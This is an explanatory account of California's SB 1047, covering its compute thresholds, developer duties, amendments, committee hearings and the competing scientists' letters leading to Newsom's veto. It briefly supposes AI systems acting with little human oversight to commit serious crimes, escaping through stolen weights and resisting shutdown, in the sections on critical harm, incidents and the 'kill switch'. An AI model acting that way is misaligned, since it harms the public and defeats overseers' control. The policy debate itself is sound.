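# The AI scientists' rival letters over California's SB 1047, Governor Newsom's veto and SB 53

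## What SB 1047 would have required and how the text changed

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or very large economic damage, and to take precautions before training and before release. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, all advocacy groups, sponsored it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*), while the AI company Anthropic gave the amended version measured support.

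The bill also divided some of the best-known scientists in the field. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, also supported it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, opposed the bill. So did Ion Stoica, who teaches computer science at Berkeley and co-founded the data company Databricks, and Fei-Fei Li, who was co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute and, Kohler noted, was reportedly developing an AI start-up.

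### Which models and which harms

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for legislators, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples that spring. The bill covered models based on the scale of their training rather than their capabilities. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing.

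To be covered, a model's training had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Together these thresholds imply a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. Once computing became cheaper than that, the cost threshold would have determined which models were covered, and a run of more than 10^26 operations that cost $60 million would have been exempt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognized this problem in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). From 2027 a state body could have revised the operations threshold by regulation, but only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, apart from an inflation adjustment.

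Wiener justified the threshold of 10^26 operations to the Senate Judiciary Committee by explaining that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. He said the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so the next tenfold increase was the prudent place to start testing. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number. By Wiener's estimate, the bill covered no model that existed when the committees debated it. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that size is a poor measure of risk, since a small model in the wrong hands can be more dangerous than a large one.

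Another threshold covered fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on additional data. It mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Legislators usually called these models open source. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have legally become a developer only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Below that threshold the fine-tuner had no obligations, and the June text left the original developer responsible for the altered copy. The final text is less clear. Its clause on lightly fine-tuned copies repeats the words about exceeding $10 million. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes the cheapest modifications, whether intentionally or through a drafting error.

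The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that anyone could vouch for a model across so wide a range of later changes. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. OpenAI told its customers that a model's behaviour begins to shift after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee estimated at 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. The committee's remedy was to let the regulator revise the fine-tuning threshold as evidence came in.

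The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it; or other grave harms of comparable severity. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The harm did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the dangerous information elsewhere.

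### A developer's duties

Under the final text, a developer's duties began before it trained a model. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's precautions, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. Senior personnel had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

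Under the bill, before releasing a covered model or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, a developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. The developer then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer made this judgement without needing an official's approval in advance, though a court might later review it.

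The bill would have required developers to be able to promptly halt training and shut down every covered model and derivative under their control, a requirement critics called a "kill switch". When doing so, developers would have had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines those customers were using.

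An independent auditor would have examined each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. A safety incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm and involved theft or escape of the weights, failure of critical controls, unauthorised use to cause critical harm, or a model acting without a user's request.

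SB 1047 would have let employees take concerns to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner, and barred developers from stopping them or retaliating. The protection would have covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and applied even when the model fell below the bill's thresholds or the employer had broken no law. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

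The attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing for damages, injunctions and civil penalties. The main penalty would have been capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. It would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, how closely it had followed the plan, how thoroughly it had investigated the risks, and how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

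### The route through the Legislature

A California senator's bill goes to the Senate committees that cover its subject, then to the appropriations committee, which weighs its cost to the state, and then to a vote of the full Senate. The Assembly repeats these steps. If the Assembly changes the text, the Senate must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor to sign or veto. Both appropriations committees placed SB 1047 on the "suspense file", a holding list for bills with significant costs, before letting it through. The dates and votes come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which reproduces the bill's official history.

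| Date in 2024 | Stage | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction in the Senate | – |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
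| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agreement to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Delivery to the governor | – |
| 29 September | Veto | – |

Other figures for the Assembly floor vote still circulate. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41–9 that evening, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave 49–15. Assembly members may add or change their votes after the roll call if the outcome stays the same, which accounts for the low early count. The senator's figure and the official one both total 64 votes, so a single member switching from aye to no would explain the difference. Opposition in the Senate grew from one senator in May to nine in August, although the August text required less of developers.

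### Three versions of the text

SB 1047 was originally titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The Legislature printed ten amended versions between March and August. The amendments that most changed what the scientists were arguing about were those made by the Assembly's privacy committee in June and those Wiener accepted in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August.

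| Provision | Introduced 7 February | Amendments of 18 June, in print 20 June | Amendments of 15 August, in print 19 August (final wording 22 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or adopt a plan giving "reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
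| Criminal penalties | Safety certification under penalty of perjury | Compliance certification under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause; a signed statement of compliance |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Division moves to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | No Division; the agency writes regulations, a nine-member board approves them, and developers report to the attorney general |
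| Reach of shutdown | All copies and derivatives in a person's custody, control or possession | The covered model, and derivatives that the developer controls | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls |
| Cost threshold | None | $100 million for training | $100 million for training, $10 million for fine-tuning |
| Source | California Legislature | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | California Legislature |

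The February bill centered on a "positive safety determination". Before training began, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, and if it could, it was exempt from most of the other duties. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the bill required developers only to determine whether they could rule such capabilities out, and that those who could not might still train under safeguards. By June the determination had been renamed the "limited duty exemption", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed it. The committee reasoned that if models above the threshold were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them in advance.

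The same committee rewrote the shutdown clause, which had alarmed open-weight developers because a model's maker cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The new wording let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, and it excluded derivatives outside their control. This already excluded downloaded copies, since even an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. But the June text still listed "a covered model" without limiting it to models under the developer's control, and the final version added that limit.

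In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, explained the August changes. He wrote that "reasonable care" is the usual standard in injury law and suited a technology whose harms nobody could wholly foresee. The amendments removed the Division because stakeholders feared too much bureaucracy. Developers still had to record their tests before release, but no longer had to specify them before training. The August text also limited the main civil penalty to cases of harm or imminent risk. The June text had applied that condition to injunctions and damages but not to penalties. Kohler reported that some advocates of regulation considered the result a watered-down compromise.

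The scientists' letters addressed different versions of the bill. In July the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described a bill that still contained "reasonable assurance" and a Frontier Model Division. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig published their letter of support on 7 August, eight days before the committee adopted the amendments, so they were endorsing a stricter bill than the one that passed. The September petition for a veto, headed by Stoica, concerned the final text. On 27 September Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) accused opponents of misdescribing the required confidence in a model's safety, the meaning of perjury, the scope of the "kill switch" and the range of developers covered. The Legislature had rewritten the provisions on all four since February, so a criticism that was fair to one version could be wrong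 about a later one.

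## February to July 2024: scientists in the committee stage

Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047 from its first week. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement Senator Scott Wiener's office published on 8 February 2024, included statements from both. Hinton wrote that the risks of powerful AI were "very real", that the bill approached them sensibly, and that legislation needed "real teeth". Bengio wrote that AI systems above a certain level of capability could endanger democracies and public safety, so they needed proper testing and safety measures. Neither described how a disaster might happen or how likely it was. Their statements carried weight because of who they were, and Wiener's office introduced them as the two most cited machine learning researchers in the world.

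The office's only figures on wider scientific opinion came from a survey of AI researchers. Seventy percent wanted their field to give safety more priority, and 73 percent had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups obtaining AI. These figures are evidence that researchers were worried about AI, but not that they supported a particular law.

Wiener's office did not explain how it had obtained the two statements. The bill's sponsors are the most likely go-betweens. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind one sponsor, had organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI that both Hinton and Bengio signed. After the veto in September 2024, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), offered journalists interviews with Bengio,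 Russell and Lessig through a contact at the Center. So the sponsors were arranging access to scientists by the end of the campaign, but this does not prove that they recruited anyone in February. Bengio, at least, was already active on his own. He called the bill a major step towards requirements he had recommended to legislators.

### Whom the committees cited

Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March to oppose SB 1047, arguing that the bill forced developers to write "speculative fiction" about threats with no basis in reality. In its analysis for the 2 April hearing, the committee replied that leading academics and industry figures had publicly said the opposite. It quoted the extinction statement and reprinted the endorsements Hinton and Bengio had written for Wiener in February.

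This was a good answer to the suggestion that only fantasists believed in such threats, but a weaker one to the claim that the threats lacked evidence, because the committee cited the scientists' conclusions without any of their reasons. None of the analysis's 13 footnotes cites a scientific paper or safety test results. The analysis gives no reference for Wiener's statement that tests had found warning signs in existing models.

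The committee also treated concern about AI as support for the bill. It named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories of the extinction statement. Yet OpenAI and Google came to oppose SB 1047, and Amodei said in June that such regulation was premature and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies, according to Goldman (2024) in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*.

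The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted much of the Senate's material in its 18 June analysis. The table shows how each committee used the main expert sources.

| Expert source | Senate Judiciary, 2 April | Assembly Privacy, 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles (2017), a set of 23 guidelines for AI that the Legislature endorsed in 2018 | Evidence that AI risks may be catastrophic or existential | Same passage |
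| Open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models (2023), signed by Russell | Evidence that regulation is urgent | Same passage |
| Extinction statement (2023), signed by Hinton and Bengio | Evidence of urgency, and a rebuttal to Chamber of Progress | Evidence of urgency |
| Hinton's and Bengio's endorsements of the bill | Rebuttal to Chamber of Progress | Absent |
| Fei-Fei Li, speaking to the *Washington Post* | Support for a public computing cluster | Absent |
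| Letter from AI company employees (June 2024) | Not yet published | Opening passage |

The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Li's remark that the public sector lagged behind industry in resources and talent, and used it to argue for CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 would have created. But Li had not endorsed the bill, and by mid-July Goldman had listed her among its opponents.

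Neither committee reported any disagreement among scientists. In April, the registered opponents were nine trade associations. By June there were 19, including the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. Two more groups would oppose the bill unless its author amended it. The only university on either committee's lists, Chapman University, supported the bill. A legislator who relied on the analyses would have concluded that scientists supported the bill and businesses opposed it.

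A fairly innocent explanation is that committee staff summarise the letters they receive, and the scientists who disliked the bill mostly spoke elsewhere. They may also have been slow to notice it. Wiener told the Assembly committee that he had published an outline in September 2023 to invite comment but received little, and that heavy feedback began only about two months before the June hearing. This timing excuses the Senate's staff more than the Assembly's, because the heavy feedback had begun well before the Assembly hearing.

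The Assembly's staff looked for evidence on technical questions but relied on unusual sources. They cited a blog post from Factorial Funds for the computing power behind existing models and a Twitter post for the leaked GPT-4 figures. They acknowledged that this evidence settled little. They thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and accepted that models above the bill's threshold might turn out to be harmless. The analysis includes no scientist's view for or against these judgements, which were the staff's own.

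### The employees' letter and the "bare minimum"

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that current and former employees of AI companies had published earlier that month. The employees warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality to losing control of autonomous AI, which they said could end in human extinction. They argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and asked the companies to commit to greater openness. The committee described the signatories as OpenAI staff, although LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* reported that some came from Google.

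The letter was addressed to companies and did not ask for SB 1047. The committee itself connected the two, presenting the bill as a way to strengthen the companies' weak obligations to share what they knew. It called the amended text a strong framework for oversight in the face of the extinction risk the employees had described. Using the employees' words let the committee raise the risk of human extinction without having to defend the forecast.

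The letter probably affected the bill's protection for whistleblowers. The employees had complained that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. On 18 June Wiener agreed to expand the bill's existing protections, and the final text addressed this complaint. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told reporters she had helped add the protections because insiders felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements. She was also under pressure from a recent *Vox* report, noted by LAist, that OpenAI made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing valuable stock.

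Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team, gave an example, alleging that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that OpenAI's safety rules required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. Prompt reporting is the more plausible outcome, because the bill's testing duties applied only to models larger than any that existed in 2022, while its final whistleblower clause also covered smaller ones.

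The committee concluded that basic risk assessments, along with a ban on releasing models in extreme cases, were the "bare minimum that Californians should expect" of the industry. Seven weeks later, Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell told TIME in their August letter that the bill was the "bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They may have borrowed the phrase from the committee, but it is a stock expression and they used it differently. The committee was describing what the public could fairly ask of companies that had already promised such tests, while the scientists were judging the bill as regulation and implying that anything weaker would fail.

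### Who testified on 18 June

The hearings left little time to discuss science. Each side could call two main witnesses, who had two minutes each, and everyone else could state only a name, an organisation and a position. The transcripts in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) and *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) show that the same limits applied at the judiciary committees' hearings.

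No senior AI scientist spoke at the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the witnesses in favour were Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, and Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, who had founded an AI start-up. The witnesses against were Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce and a representative, unnamed in the transcript, of a San Diego weather-forecasting company. That representative was the only main witness to claim scientific standing ("I'm a scientist"). Wiener alluded to Hinton and Bengio when he told members that some of the inventors of modern AI supported the bill.

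The best technical evidence came from Chris Painter, who took no side on the bill. He was policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what testing for catastrophic risks involved, Painter estimated that gathering early evidence that an existing model lacked a hazardous capability took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and single-digit millions. That was less than a tenth of the price of a $100 million training run. His estimate weakened the argument that testing would ruin the companies the bill covered, but had no bearing on the other costs opponents feared, such as liability for what customers did with a model.

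### The camps form in public

Goldman reported on 15 July that Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun, Li and Andrew Ng, the founder of the Google Brain research team, opposed it. Ng had spoken to Wiener by telephone, but said that Wiener had not said much and that the later amendments did not address his concerns. LAist reported that at a symposium in May, Governor Newsom had said it was important to respond when inventors of AI such as Hinton called for regulation, but had also warned lawmakers against overreach.

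Investors and founders organised much of the opposition to the bill. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. They objected to holding developers liable for misuse, to thresholds that would soon look arbitrary, to vague wording, and to a "kill switch" that they thought amounted to a ban on open-source AI. The committee's new shutdown clause of 18 June largely met the last objection.

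A coalition letter to the Legislature, which the think tank R Street published as *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, made a more detailed case against the bill as it stood before those amendments. It argued that the bill would treat competitors unfairly, because a company that spent just over $100 million on a model would fall under the law permanently, while a rival that trained an equivalent model six months later, when computing was cheaper, might escape it. It also argued that the law could set back safety research if it discouraged developers from releasing open models, which researchers examine to learn how models work and how to make them safe.

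Both sides also misdescribed the bill. The coalition said developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, but the text required "reasonable assurance", which explicitly did not mean full or practical certainty. Wiener, replying to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. But the June text allowed civil penalties even if no harm had occurred.

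Each side also questioned the other's motives. Garry Tan, who ran Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters by pointing to their links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with the risk of human extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, said venture capitalists would have opposed the bill whatever it contained.

### Regulating applications or technology

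LeCun and Ng's main objection was that the law should regulate how people use AI, not the underlying technology. They argued that a general-purpose model has countless uses, most of which its developer cannot foresee. Whether it does harm depends on the user, so the user should be responsible. If developers are held responsible for what strangers do with their models, they will release fewer of them, which will also hurt the smaller companies that build on those models. Ng was open to some regulation, and told Goldman that he would welcome a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography, a harmful use that legislators could define and prohibit.

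To illustrate this argument, the weather forecaster told the committee that a forecast could help a landowner prevent wildfires but also help an arsonist choose a dry day. The witness said California already had laws against fraud and cybercrime and should enforce those instead of restricting "linear algebra that you teach in high school". The example illustrates the principle better than it illustrates the bill's effects. The witness conceded that SB 1047 would not cover the company's current model, and the June text excluded harms from information that was already publicly accessible.

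Some critics accepted part of the case for regulating models. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, agreed that developers should be more accountable but objected that the bill was written with large companies in mind. Jernite said that public institutions and coalitions of researchers also train models and contribute to the scientific understanding that good regulation depends on.

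Wiener replied to Goldman that other bills before the Legislature already dealt with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, and that one bill could not do everything. At the hearing he agreed that AI was linear algebra but said its scale mattered, because developers were using it to build extraordinarily powerful models. He also pointed out that anyone could already sue a developer under ordinary injury law, for far smaller harms than those in SB 1047. This was true but less reassuring than it sounded, because the bill would have left that liability in place, as he confirmed when a member asked. Bauer-Kahan said more broadly that the law usually applies only after harm occurs, and that some harms are too catastrophic to wait for.

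Her argument exposes the main weakness in regulating applications alone. Punishing the user works fairly well for fraud, where a court can identify the culprit and order compensation, but no court can compensate for mass casualties, and a terrorist may not fear a lawsuit. If a model did serious harm while acting largely on its own, there might be no malicious user to punish.

But the case for acting early depends on how likely such harms are, and the committee stage produced very little on that question. Nobody at the hearing estimated the probability. Bauer-Kahan observed that nobody had objected to the bill's definition of critical harm, but LeCun and Ng could have agreed that such harm would be terrible without accepting that the next generation of models might cause it. Kagan told members that the next generation might pose such risks, and Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting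 until the risks were better known. Wiener answered that lawmakers had acted too late on data privacy and social media.

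## August 2024: the scientists' rival statements, argument by argument

Until August the scientists had mostly endorsed SB 1047 in a few lines or criticised it in remarks to reporters. Between 6 and 15 August 2024 they argued about it in writing. In a *Fortune* article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill...*, Li (2024) called the bill well-meaning but predicted that it would hurt small companies, open-source programmers and universities while doing nothing about bias or deepfakes. A day later, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) urged Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses to support the bill. It stressed how little the bill demanded, since there was no licensing system and companies did not need an agency's permission to train or release a model.

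A larger group of academics came out against the bill the same week. CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reported that faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven University of California campuses had signed a statement of opposition, along with postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. It did not name the signers or give a total. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a critical review that collected objections to the bill, quoted an open letter that is probably the same document. Context Fund counted 43 California academics, 21 academics from elsewhere and six people from industry among the letter's signers.

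Bengio answered Li in *Fortune* on 15 August with *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). A note under the article disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated it, so the link between scientist and senator is on record here, unlike in February. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded an AI company, also wrote Li an open letter that went through her account of the bill point by point.

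Li, the researchers and the four professors all wrote about the same version of the bill, which FastDemocracy dates to 3 July. The next version was not printed until 19 August. Judging by Foley & Lardner's July summary, the 3 July version matched the wording on fine-tuning and "reasonable assurance" that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed in June. The June text is therefore the fairest standard for checking most of their claims. Bengio's reply came out on the morning of the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the August amendments.

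### Whether catastrophe was likely enough to act on

Bengio and colleagues feared that people would use AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that the danger would grow as companies built agents that could act without human direction. They admitted that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain, but called them "probable and significant enough" to justify mandatory testing and saw a real possibility that some would emerge within years. They gave no probability, described no chain of events and cited no experiment, relying instead on their standing as experts who understood the systems.

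On the opposing side, Context Fund quotes LeCun telling policymakers to ignore "fringe AI doomers" and Ng saying that the extinction scenario had little basis in reality. The academics who signed the researchers' statement called the bill's public benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". None of these quotations contains an estimate of the risk either, so a legislator who wanted to know how likely a catastrophe was would have found authorities on both sides but very little to help decide between them.

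The bill's own campaign was more careful than its most famous supporters. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a briefing on the website that hosted the August letter, conceded that existing models lacked the extreme capabilities the bill was aimed at. It said it was possible that models trained in the next couple of years would have them. That is a weaker claim than calling it probable, and it was much easier to defend in August 2024.

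Bengio and colleagues also made an argument that doesn't depend on predicting whether the risks are real. They wrote that if the risks are science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them, and if the risks are real, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared. The trouble with the first half is that a company has to pay for tests, audits and lawyers even if there are no risks to find.

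In June, Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR had estimated that early evidence that a model lacked a hazardous capability would cost single-digit millions of dollars or less. The smallest cyberattack loss that counted as a critical harm was $500 million. If a developer spent $5 million per model, the testing would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a loss by one percentage point, or by less if lives were at stake. On these figures, a person could think catastrophe unlikely and still favour the tests. But the calculation leaves out the academics' main worry, that developers would decide not to release open models. Nobody on either side estimated the value of those models.

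Li objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. This was a complaint about priorities, and her article never called catastrophic risk improbable. Marcus wrote that she claimed to favour AI governance but proposed nothing to deal with mass casualties, large cyberattacks or AI models that commit serious crimes on their own. He preferred SB 1047 because there was no other serious proposal.

Bengio tried to connect the harms he feared with harms already visible. He pointed to an open-source model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could take the model back once it was public. The example shows why the decision to release a model is worth examining in advance, but it does not show that SB 1047 would have helped. This was not a "critical harm" as the bill defined it, and no model then in existence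 was large enough to be covered.

### Whether anyone could measure dangerous capabilities

In their statement, the researchers doubted the danger and also objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". If they were right, the bill would have required developers to certify something that nobody knew how to measure.

The objection is stronger against forecasting than against assessment, because a developer who forecasts must judge what a model will be able to do before it exists. In a comment that Context Fund collected, the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley thought the bill naive on this point. The June amendments had removed the early "positive safety determination" but left some forecasting in place. Before training began, a developer still had to name specific tests, and the results that would be enough to provide reasonable assurance that neither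 the model nor altered copies of it posed an unreasonable risk. In August, Wiener accepted language that required only a testing procedure designed with reasonable care. This met part of the researchers' objection, whether or not their statement prompted it.

A finished model is easier to assess, but tests can show danger more conclusively than safety. If testers get a model to produce a working plan for a cyberattack, they know it can do so. If they fail, the model may be harmless, or they may not have tried the right prompts or additional training. The bill's drafters knew this and required the tests to consider what other people might do to the model later. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes a conclusive result harder to get.

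Bengio and Marcus, who supported the bill, replied that leading companies had already promised the White House and a summit in Seoul that they would take similar measures. The bill's scientific supporters did not defend the tests themselves. The companies' promises suggest that they considered testing practicable, but provide little evidence about whether a model that passes is safe.

The House Science Committee Democrats raised a related doubt later in August, citing a statistical analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of the idea that new abilities emerge suddenly in large language models. The three researchers attribute many apparent jumps to the way tests are scored. If abilities grow smoothly, they are easier to forecast, but a smooth curve does not show the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

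Supporters argued that if the measurements are poor, the law should require more of them, since a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has no grounds for calling it safe. The researchers could reply that a developer who cannot measure a risk cannot give reasonable assurance about it either, so a testing law becomes a ban on release. The June text weakened this objection by not requiring certainty, and the August standard of "reasonable care" weakened it further, because a developer can take care even when measurements are imperfect.

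Another question was who would do the measuring. Bengio and colleagues counted the bill's reliance on self-assessment among its merits, but a few paragraphs later they blamed self-regulation for the disasters at the aircraft maker Boeing. In his reply to Li, Bengio likewise praised self-assessment and then insisted that corporations must not "grade their own homework". The bill's text partly reconciles these positions. Developers would have run their own tests, but under a legal duty and with outside scrutiny. The June text would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The final text replaced this with yearly audits.

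### Responsibility for what others do

Li wrote that the bill would hold both the person who misused a model and its original developer liable. She argued that no developer, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs", could predict every possible use, so developers would pull back and act defensively.

Marcus replied that the bill did not require anyone to predict every use. It covered a short list of extreme harms, and even for those it asked for reasonable safeguards, not complete prevention. Bengio and colleagues had made a similar point the week before, noting that the bill did not impose strict liability, which would have made companies liable for a catastrophe however careful they had been.

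Marcus was right about the bill's scope. A budding coder would not have counted as a developer under the bill without a training budget above $100 million or an enormous fine-tuning run. But Li also had a valid concern. The June text made developers responsible for guarding against other people's conduct, including what strangers did with altered copies, and a court could have penalised a developer for neglecting this duty even before anyone was harmed. TIME reported that the bill limited a developer's liability once someone else had significantly modified the model. The threshold for this was generous to modifiers, since "significantly" meant at least 3 × 10^25 operations of additional training.

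Bengio defended the principle by comparing AI with cars, electrical appliances and buildings, which all have to meet safety rules. The comparison supports a duty to test a product more than a duty to stop a determined criminal, because a carmaker must fit working brakes but is not usually liable for a driver who aims the car at a crowd. A closer comparison would be a product whose main danger is deliberate misuse and whose seller is the last person able to keep it from the wrong buyer. Supporters thought the most capable future models would be products of that kind and opponents did not, so the dispute over liability depended on how dangerous those models would be.

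The August letter's best-known line was that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. TIME and Marcus repeated it. The comparison was probably fair for specialised rules, but the number of regulations is a poor guide to legal exposure. Anyone injured by an AI company's carelessness could already sue under ordinary injury law, as Wiener himself had told the Assembly.

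### The shutdown requirement and open-weight models

Li's account of the bill was weakest here. She wrote that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch" that could shut it down at any time. She argued that programmers would be reluctant to write code or collaborate if they feared that the software they built on might be deleted, and that this would devastate the open-source community.

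Bengio replied that the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models under their control, and that this exception existed so that open-source developers could comply. Marcus read the bill's latest version the same way.

Li's fear had a basis in earlier drafts. The 5 June text, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every machine held by the original developer or by anyone operating a computing cluster. A student running a downloaded model on rented machines could reasonably have wondered whether the owner of those machines would have to switch it off. The text exempted models obtained under certain standard licences, but the exception was convoluted, and the Chamber of Commerce called it unnecessarily difficult to interpret.

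On 18 June, seven weeks before Li's article, the Assembly committee replaced that definition with one that excluded a model on a student's computer. Li's description was therefore out of date when she published it, apart from some loose wording in the bill that Wiener tightened in August.

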